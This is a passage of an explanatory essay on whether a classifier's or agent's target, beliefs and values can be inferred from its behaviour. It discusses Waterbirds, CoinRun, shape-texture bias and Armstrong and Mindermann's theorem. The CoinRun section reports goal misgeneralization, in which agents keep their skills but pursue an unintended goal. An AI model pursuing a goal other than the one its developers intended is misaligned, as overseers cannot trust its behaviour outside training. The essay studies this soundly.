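The network trained without any exceptions did worse than guessing when the background was wrong, so the background was pushing it towards wrong answers. But on a grey background it sorted the birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds. If its target had been the background, it would have had nothing to base its answers on. A tester can establish this from inputs and outputs alone.

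A blank area can itself act as a cue, as Kirichenko and colleagues warn about another dataset, but here the grey is the same behind every bird. If it pushed all the answers towards one label, accuracy would fall for the other kind of bird, and worst-group accuracy stayed high.

The network in the last row had no backgrounds to rely on during Waterbirds training, yet its accuracy with backgrounds was only 75.2%, about the same as for the network trained with 95% matching. A distracting or unfamiliar background can apparently cause errors even when it is neither the target nor a cue that the network learned from those labels, so a drop in accuracy alone does not establish either.

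Kirichenko and colleagues also found that bird and background contribute almost separately to the score. In log odds, the score for a whole picture is close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background. Adding log odds means multiplying odds, as in Bayes' rule. Suppose a landbird's appearance favours "landbird" by 10 to 1, and the water behind it favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1, as it would if 95% of each kind appeared on a matching background. Together they favour "waterbird" by 1.9 to 1, so the answer is wrong. If the bird were clearer and favoured "landbird" by 30 to 1, the answer would be right.

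On this description, the classifier's target is the kind of bird, and its false belief is that backgrounds are still as informative as they were in training. This description fits the results better than one in which the target is the background. That better fit doesn't rule out a target that mixes bird and background, because of the disjunction problem.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer turns its internal measurements of a picture, called features, into scores. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the trained network's last layer with one fitted on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups, leaving the rest unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The original features must already have contained most of the information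 needed for the tasks.

Ignoring the background lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by how common it was in training, because the background usually matches the bird.

In our decision rule, a belief is the probability that, with a target and a threshold, reproduces the answer. In that sense, the original network didn't believe that the bird was a landbird, even though its features contained that information, because the last layer outweighed or ignored it. The information was closer to evidence that the network had and didn't use well. The features also contain information about the background, so someone could presumably fit a last layer that reports land or water instead. The features alone therefore don't determine the target, and in this experiment the balanced labels determined it.

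Another of the paper's experiments shows most clearly what the features add to the answers. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one item from a harder pair (the digits 7 and 9, a coat and a dress, or a car and a truck). In one version, the halves always matched during training. When tested on mismatched halves, the networks followed the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%.

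Those answers made the networks look equally unable to detect what the bottom half showed. But Kirichenko and colleagues could recover this from the features with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, though not for the cars and trucks. A network may ignore a property because it never learned to detect it, or because it detects it but gives it too little weight. The answers to mismatched pictures can be the same in both cases, but fitting a new last layer can repair only the second.

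Later work suggests this repair is less dependable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of examples within each group, and the method's accuracy fell substantially on handwritten digits with misleading colours. The same paper discusses a known fault in Waterbirds itself, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, so a classifier that identifies those birds correctly is marked wrong.

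A method's success on one dataset is also a poor guide to its success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods' scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their scores on CelebA, and negatively with their scores on NICO++. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods under strong misleading cues and with very few unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds but only 6.6% on coloured digits.

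### The coin that moved

A classifier gives one short answer to each picture, which reveals little about why it went wrong. A system that acts over many steps gives the tester more evidence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

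The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to use them for a different goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

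*p*_agt(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

The first sum runs over possible goals *R* and the second over "devices" *d*, which are policies with no assumed goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets low reward in the new setting and, on average, the first sum is larger than the second. In a small grid world, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and failed from a new starting point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward, and Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

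Counting coins is a poor way to test an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Suppose an agent that pursues coins would get 95% of them, and one that merely moves right would get them at the baseline rate. Each coin collected then favours the coin goal by about 1.7 to 1, while each coin missed favours moving right by about 9 to 1.

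Besides "move right", the agent's target might also have been the wall that the coin stood next to in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. A tester who read only those estimates would have inferred a different target from the one that fits the agent's movements.

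Even this agent may have had a false belief instead of a different goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. An agent that wants coins, fails to recognise the one in front of it and expects to find one at the far right would also run right. Going through the wall is some evidence against this explanation, since the coin had always been in front of the wall in training, but an agent that had found no coin there might reasonably keep looking. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to separate failures of capability from failures of goal in classifiers, and the problem is easier with an agent but still present.

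The results on prevention are more straightforward. When only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Exceptions can be too rare to help. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, and training may never correct so small a loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a version of this. It recommends training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable result. In theory, ideal training of this kind is robust to goal misgeneralization, but in the paper's experiments, current methods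 reduced the problem without always preventing it.

### Finding the pictures that separate targets

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which two cues they wanted to separate, but someone testing an unfamiliar classifier may not. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, searches for candidate cues automatically. In their example, every cow in a set of images stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could label every image correctly by looking at either the animal or the ground.

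DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which must all classify the labelled training pictures correctly. Training also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures from a new setting towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer helps as little as possible in predicting another's. If training simply rewarded disagreement, one head could give the opposite of another's answer to every new picture while using the same cue. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head that gets those right.

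On a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird type in training, the head chosen from DivDis's two had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, because both had learned much the same thing. In the task with a digit above a car or truck, a single label was enough to pick the better head. But on the standard version of CelebA, DivDis reached only 55%.

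A tester could adapt this by showing the separating pictures to the classifier instead of to a person, and keeping whichever head agrees with its answers. If the tester also trained the heads on the classifier's answers, the procedure would use only inputs and outputs. It would still need unlabelled pictures in which the correlation fails, and it could only find targets that one of its heads had learned.

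Looking for pictures the classifier is unsure about is less reliable. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model which has learned a misleading cue also bases its uncertainty on that cue. If a classifier has learned to rely on indoor scenes, it may give a cat on a lawn a score of 0.02. A tester who searched for scores near 0.5 would miss that picture, although it is one of the most useful.

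### Shape against texture

Shape and texture are harder to separate than birds and backgrounds, because they belong to the same object. In ordinary photographs, anything shaped like a cat usually has fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture by using silhouettes and line drawings. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters, did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so these images may have been too unfamiliar.

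They therefore made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 such images from 16 categories. They used only originals that all four tested networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, raised its figure to 81%. The preference therefore depended heavily on the training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues later raised ResNet-50's figure from 21.4% to 34% by refitting only the last layer on the repainted photographs,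 so some of the preference for texture lay in how the network weighted its features.

The result became influential, but researchers now dispute what it shows. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the textures included colour and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking icons that showed shapes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

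Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes. With the six-by-six grid, people kept 76% and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent network, kept 65%.

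This measures something different from the original experiment. A network may favour texture over shape when the two conflict, yet not need texture to classify images. The new measurement also has a weakness. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out, shuffling may have lowered accuracy more than smoothing because it destroyed more information about what the object was.

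Jiang and colleagues estimated the damage by measuring how far apart the categories remained, relative to the spread within each category, on a fixed set of hand-designed image features. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape. But the disagreement remains open, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, and their measure of damage depends on the features they chose.

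### Hearts, kidneys and impossible pictures

The conflicting pictures show animals that don't exist, such as a cat with elephant skin. A test for Quine's example would also need inputs like this. Suppose a classifier takes body scans and answers "yes" to every creature with a heart. Since these creatures all have kidneys too, ordinary scans can't show whether the classifier detects hearts or kidneys. The tester could edit a scan to erase the kidneys, which is easy because a classifier accepts any grid of numbers, even one showing a creature that couldn't live.

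A classifier's answer to such an input may only reflect how unusual the input is. For example, it might return "no" for the edited scan because of a smudge where the kidneys had been. The tester can check for this by making a similar edit to an organ that neither hypothesis involves. If the classifier returns "no" only when the kidneys are removed, the answer is probably not just a reaction to an unusual input.

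Each cue also has to be recognisable in the final picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that this often wasn't true of the shape-and-texture pictures. They asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. When networks could answer with any of their usual labels instead of only those on a short list, 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so about three quarters matched neither.

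Reporting only the balance between the two cues hides this. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape preference as one that recognises 80% and 20%. With cleaner pictures, networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures, and agreement among people rose to 0.98 and 0.80. Artificial inputs can therefore be a fair test, but the tester has to show that they are.

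The classifier may have had no preference until the tester forced it to choose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The line was always yellow in training, so the agent's target could have been either "yellow things" or "yellow line". Neither new object is a yellow line, so the test may only show which substitute the agent goes to when its original target is missing.

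Geirhos and colleagues told their human observers that there was no right or wrong answer, and this seems correct, because a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin doesn't show a real animal that could make one answer true. An observer's or network's answer is good evidence about how it will treat similar pictures. It is weaker evidence about which target it had when shape and texture always agreed, because there may have been no fact about that.

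Some properties can't be separated, even in an artificial picture. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so nobody can draw one that is "three-sided" but not "three-angled". If two targets agree on every possible input, no behavioural test can distinguish them. This doesn't matter for predicting the classifier's answers, because both targets give the same predictions.

### Wanting to say "yes" and believing "cat"

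The LessWrong commenter's claim fixes the target as cats, so if the threshold is also known, a wrong answer can apparently be blamed on a false belief. But this takes for granted that the answer follows from the belief in the usual way. A program might instead compute the right belief and then print its two answers the wrong way round. For one picture of a cat, the possibilities are:

| Belief that it is a cat | Link from belief to answer | Answer |
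|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | normal | yes |
| 0.03 | normal | no |
| 0.97 | reversed | no |
| 0.03 | reversed | yes |

If we fix the target, we know which answer is right, but not whether a wrong answer came from a false belief or a faulty link. A classifier with both faults can also answer correctly, because the two can cancel out.

The boundary between a belief and its link to the answer is also partly a choice. In the Waterbirds network, the features carried good information about the bird, but the final score was wrong. If we locate the belief in the score, the belief was false and the link to the answer worked. We could instead locate it in the features, which would make the belief roughly right and the last layer a faulty link. Describing the features as evidence, as above, puts the boundary at the score, but both descriptions fit the same network and the same answers.

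If a system follows instructions, the tester can also change what it should say without changing the picture. Suppose a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture of a cat contains a cat, and the tester then asks it to say "yes" if there is no cat. If the model believes there is no cat, it should now answer "yes". If it believes there is one but has a habit of saying "no", it will probably say "no" again. This separates the model's belief from its tendency to give a certain answer, which the commenter treated as inseparable.

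Rewording the question so that the correct answer flips can detect a habit of saying "no" but not a consistent reversal. A model that correctly believes there is a cat, but always gives the opposite of the answer it should, will say "no" to the original question and "yes" to the reworded one. A model that follows its instructions and believes there is no cat will give the same answers.

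## Why behaviour alone cannot fix both beliefs and values

More questions might separate a model that consistently reverses its answers from one with a false belief, but no number of questions can establish what a model wants from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a record of what an agent would do in every situation is compatible with the agent wanting anything. Mati_Roy cited this theorem in reply to the better-evidence test.

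Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly interested in people. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people act optimally apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a researcher has to infer both the mistakes and the preferences from the same behaviour.

### The theorem

In the theorem, a policy, π, is a function that assigns an action to every state the agent could be in. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every pair of a state and an action, and represents what the agent wants. A planner, *p*, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything between wanting and acting, such as knowledge, reasoning, false beliefs and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

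For our classifier, the actions are "yes" and "no". A state consists of the scene in front of the camera and the resulting picture, so that a reward can depend on whether a cat is really there. The reward function includes the target and the penalties for errors, and the planner includes the beliefs and the rule for turning them into answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

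The proof is short, but it assumes that the observer knows the classifier's answer to every possible picture. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of three colours in each pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. These include every sharper picture, new angle, cat on a lawn and cat with elephant skin that the classifier could accept, so the observer could predict the result of any further test.

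A small example shows why all this information doesn't help. Suppose there are only three pictures. A policy answers "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. A target can include or exclude each picture, so there are also 8 targets. A planner assigns one of the 8 policies to each of the 8 targets, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible planners.

Suppose the classifier answers "yes" to the first picture only. For every possible target, exactly one-eighth of the planners turn that target into this policy. An observer who considers all planners equally plausible therefore gives the policy a probability of 1/8 under every target. By Bayes' rule, observing the policy does not change the odds between the targets.

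An observer can narrow down the possible targets by assuming something about the planner. If the classifier makes no mistakes, only one target fits. If it makes at most one mistake, four targets fit. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on how many mistakes the classifier is allowed to make, which the observer can't determine from the answers.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward achieved. If the reward function could be anything, then whatever a helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

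For example, suppose a helper has to choose one of two answers for the classifier, one worth 1 and the other −1 by the classifier's values, without knowing which is which. The wrong choice has a regret of 2. The helper can limit the expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but no strategy guarantees less. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published *Occam's razor is insufficient*, thought this part of the paper added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and recommended emphasising the argument about simplicity more.

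### One classifier, four descriptions

The planner in the proof ignores the agent's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann build two other simple pairs from the policy, in which the reward does affect the answer. The table compares the three pairs with the ordinary description of a cat classifier that misses a cat and answers "no".

| Description | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | What the planner does |
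|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to detect cats, but is mistaken | 1 | 0 | chooses what seems best, given a false belief that there is no cat |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | returns the recorded answer for each picture |
| Wants exactly the answers it gives | 0 | 1 | chooses the answer with the highest reward |
| Wants the opposite of the answers it gives | 0 | −1 | chooses the answer with the lowest reward |

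We get the pair that rewards the policy's own answers by setting the reward to 1 for whichever answer the policy gives and 0 for the other. A planner that always picks the answer with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy on every picture. We get the last pair by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pick the lowest reward instead, which again reproduces the policy because the two reversals cancel.

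If we assume that the classifier has no goal, or that its goal is to give the answers it already gives, then none of its answers is a mistake. The second assumption makes its target "pictures to which this program answers 'yes'", the extreme case of the disjunction problem discussed earlier. If we assume instead that its goal is to give the opposite answers, then every answer is a mistake.

The double reversal also works on the ordinary description. A cat classifier might answer correctly 90% of the time. Its inverse has the goal of answering "no" to every cat and "yes" to everything else, but its planner gets things backwards. The inverse fails at its goal on the 90% of pictures that the ordinary classifier gets right, and meets it by accident on the other 10%.

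In Mati_Roy's example, the cat classifier could, as far as an outside observer can tell, be a human mind that wants a flourishing human life. Its decision-making is so bad that all it does is say "cat" when it sees a cat, believing that this will fulfil its deepest desires. By Theorem 1, some planner connects those desires to that policy, so the classifier's answers can't rule this description out. We reject it for an actual image classifier because of what we know about how people build classifiers and how human minds work.

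### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't work here, even though these descriptions look contrived. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each additional bit of program.

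The shortest program that produces a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three contrived pairs. For the pair that gives the classifier no values, these instructions only have to set every reward to zero and make the planner return the policy whatever the reward is. So none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

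The number of bits that "a few more instructions" adds depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if these conversions never add more than some small number of bits, *c*. They admit that a contrived language could encode the correct pair as the single digit 0 and give every other pair an enormously long encoding, and that nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. Some steps of the argument are therefore better supported than others.

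| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | proved |
| The three contrived pairs are compatible with the policy | proved |
| The three contrived pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | proved for a reasonable language |
| Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the complexity about the same | proved for a reasonable language |
| The pair that people would judge correct is more complex than the contrived ones | conjecture |

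The NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version objected that the results are weak if the constant is large, and asked for an upper limit on it. The concern is fair, because a difference of only 20 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about a million. It seems less serious for the reversed pair. An instruction to pick the lowest value is about as long as one to pick the highest, so a large difference seems unlikely.

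Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to support the conjecture. First, a description of a person's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their own minds about it, so any account includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

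None of this shows that the correct pair is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might use a person's real preferences and biases. Extra information doesn't always require a longer program either. The shortest program for the first million digits of √2 also determines the next million, although a list of the first million doesn't contain them. The same reviewer initially called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified, but later found the explanation for it convincing and raised the paper's score.

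For a cat classifier, the conjecture is easier to believe. To describe the program as wanting to detect cats and sometimes failing, we have to specify which scenes really contain cats, including those that the program gets wrong. This requires something like a second, better cat detector. To describe the program as wanting its own answers, we only need the program. (If the description of each scene already states whether it contains a cat, this extra cost mostly disappears.)

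Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run doesn't help, because returning a recorded answer takes no longer than running the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows an explanation in which every answer gets the same reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows one in which the classifier is rewarded for whatever answer it gives. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex still allows an explanation that combines the two, using the first kind of reward for half of the pictures and the second for the other half.

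### Does a classifier want anything?

The description "wants nothing and executes a fixed list of responses" seems close to the truth for an image classifier, though it is absurd for a person. Whether it is true of the classifier depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. To take this stance, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, a cat classifier could have a cat as its target in a very minimal sense, since "it is looking for cats" predicts most of its answers. Dennett applied the stance even to a thermostat, but insisted that a person's beliefs and desires are far richer.

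The intentional stance also rules out the contrived pairs. Saying that a classifier wants to give whatever answers it gives predicts nothing until we know the answers, and assuming rationality rules out a planner that always chooses the worst option. But assuming rationality is the kind of restriction on planners that the theorem shows we need. Dennett can accept this because he thought that if two attributions predict behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

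Other philosophers think that having beliefs and values depends partly on what happens inside the system. For Fodor, wanting something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right part in producing behaviour. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a table. He concluded that it wouldn't be intelligent, however good its replies. Similarly, a table of all our classifier's answers would have the same policy as the classifier but wouldn't process pictures in the same way.

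On a view like Fodor's, an ordinary image classifier probably wants nothing. It computes a score and compares it with a cut-off, which doesn't require it to represent what would happen if it answered "yes". The loss shaped its parameters during training, but the finished program doesn't use it. "Cat classifier" would then describe only what the program is useful for.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested an approach to belief in language models that is close to Dennett's, in which belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour. They asked models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They then fitted a weight to each attribute, assuming that the odds of choosing an option rise with the weighted sum of its advantages.

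The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models gave an answer that matched the weights only 61% of the time. The choices were systematic, but the weights represent the models' priorities only if the models choose what they rate more highly. Reversing every weight and assuming that the models choose the option with the lower total would have fitted the choices equally well.

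### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and often agree. The theorem applies to these judgements too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, since they concern which desires are plausible and what counts as approximately rational.

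The better-evidence test assumes that a classifier, whatever its target, is usually right about that target when the picture is clear. Its answers to clear pictures then reveal a lot about its target. Without this assumption, a changed answer is no evidence of an earlier mistake, because the classifier may have been right the first time and wrong the second.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman show what can be done with a more detailed set of assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), they infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. Their model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to

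exp(α × expected utility)

where α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. An α of 0 means choosing at random, and a very large α means almost always choosing the best. The person may also have false beliefs about the world, or discount future rewards in a way that makes nearby temptations hard to resist. Evans and colleagues give every combination of settings within fixed limits the same starting probability, and update by Bayes' rule on what the person does.

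In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a roundabout route. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route because they know they would give in and stop there. Or they may have set out for a noodle shop, falsely believing it was open, and settled for the café when they found it closed. The model keeps both explanations and calculates how probable each is.

In another example, the person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and twice gave in to temptation, even though counting visits suggests a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

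This is possible because the formula gives every action the same probability if we reverse the signs of α and all the utilities. The reversed person wants the opposite and tends to choose badly. Evans and colleagues exclude this person by considering only non-negative values of α, a restriction that is easy to miss because it seems natural. Agreement with human judges is good evidence that the model's assumptions resemble ours, but it can't show that the assumptions are true.

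Opposite beliefs and opposite values can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls rather than folds when Bob bets confidently. She may want money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he will probably win. Looking inside the system is another way to narrow the choice between such explanations.

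If Alice follows a written program, reading it could show what she believes and what she values. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. But the reader has to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. A trained network doesn't come with such names, and last-layer retraining on the bird pictures showed that the same features can support more than one target.

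Showing Alice Bob's cards is equivalent to the better-evidence test. On seeing that his hand is weaker, she should call if she wants money and fold if she wants to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice with a human Alice, but point out that interpreting the result already requires many assumptions about how people reason.

Even a complete and readable algorithm may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and values. In the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then press another button until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. The switch may change what the agent wants, or it may interfere with an agent that wanted to press the first button all along. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes suggested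 that, similarly, a perfect model of a person's brain would help only if we could also translate it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

The training record also shows which answers the loss function favoured. If the labels were accurate, the developer rewarded the program for saying "yes" to cats, which makes a target related to cats much more plausible than a flourishing human life. But the loss depends on the program's answers, so a classifier that wants the opposite and always chooses badly would have had the same low loss. To exclude that classifier, we have to assume that training rarely produces two large errors that cancel out. This assumption is very plausible, but the classifier's behaviour doesn't establish it.

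A more radical reply is that arbitrary planners were never serious hypotheses. A planner that returns the same policy for every reward function doesn't plan, because what the agent wants makes no difference to what it does. Requiring planners to respond to rewards excludes the one used in the proof, but not the reversed planner, which responds to every change in the reward in the wrong direction. To reject that one, we can appeal to how agents arise. Evolution would be unlikely to produce an animal that reliably did the opposite of what it wanted, unless it also wanted the opposite of what helped it survive.

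The theorem also resembles a general sceptical puzzle. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but we could instead start with an empty universe and add a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Nobody gives up physics because of this, and the contrived pairs of beliefs and values need not worry us either if we only want to predict a classifier's answers, since they all predict the same answers.

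The difference appears when someone wants to help the agent get what it wants, for example when an engineer offers to remove a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wants to detect cats, the engineer should correct its answers for the cats it missed. If it wants to give the answers it already gives, there is nothing to correct, and if it wants to give the opposite answers, the engineer should reverse them all. The objection that arbitrary planners aren't worth taking seriously as hypotheses is convincing for image classifiers, because we know who made them and why. It helps less with a person who has unusual biases, because several ordinary accounts of the person's reasoning may fit their behaviour.

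### Recovering assigned motives from behaviour

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much of an agent's outlook a program can recover from the agent's behaviour. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon game, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". They then trained other neural networks to identify both from records of the 10,338 games that remained after filtering.

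The networks identified the motivation with 98–100% accuracy but the belief system with at most 34%, where guessing would give 11%. The experiment compares two kinds of values, so it does not show that beliefs are harder to infer than values. Its nine "belief systems" are the moral alignments from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". This report counts these as values because they describe how a character ranks outcomes and rules, not what it thinks is in the next room.

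Starace and Soule's explanation is that different moral outlooks often lead to the same action. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to gain an ally. Exploiting a stranger has fewer explanations, and the networks did best on chaotic evil characters, at 59.4%. They did worst on lawful neutral ones, at 23.2%. The researchers acknowledge that Llama's safety training may also have affected how it played evil characters.

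Neither figure tests the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees behaviour with no information about how wants lead to actions, but these networks trained on thousands of games labelled with the right answer, and so learned how this particular model turns an assigned motive into play. Starace and Soule also kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in line with its profile, which removed many of the characters who wanted one thing and did another. The 34% doesn't confirm the theorem either, because a better network might do better.

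The task was also easier because the networks could read the question the character asked about its surroundings before each move. Asking what a sceptre is worth, for example, strongly suggests that the character wants wealth.

In a test closer to the theorem's subject, Starace and Soule ran the trained networks, without retraining, on games played by three other language models with the same instructions. Accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and to between 11% and 22% for moral alignments. The assigned values were the same, but a different system was turning them into behaviour, and what the networks had learned about that step no longer held. Some of the decline may only reflect writing style, since one new model's questions averaged 40 words instead of 14.

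An experiment on beliefs and values as defined here would have to vary both. For example, some characters could receive a false map of the dungeon, so that one who wanted gold and one who wanted safety sometimes took the same corridor for different reasons. The experiment would then test whether a network could identify the map and the motive separately, including for a language model whose games the network had never seen.
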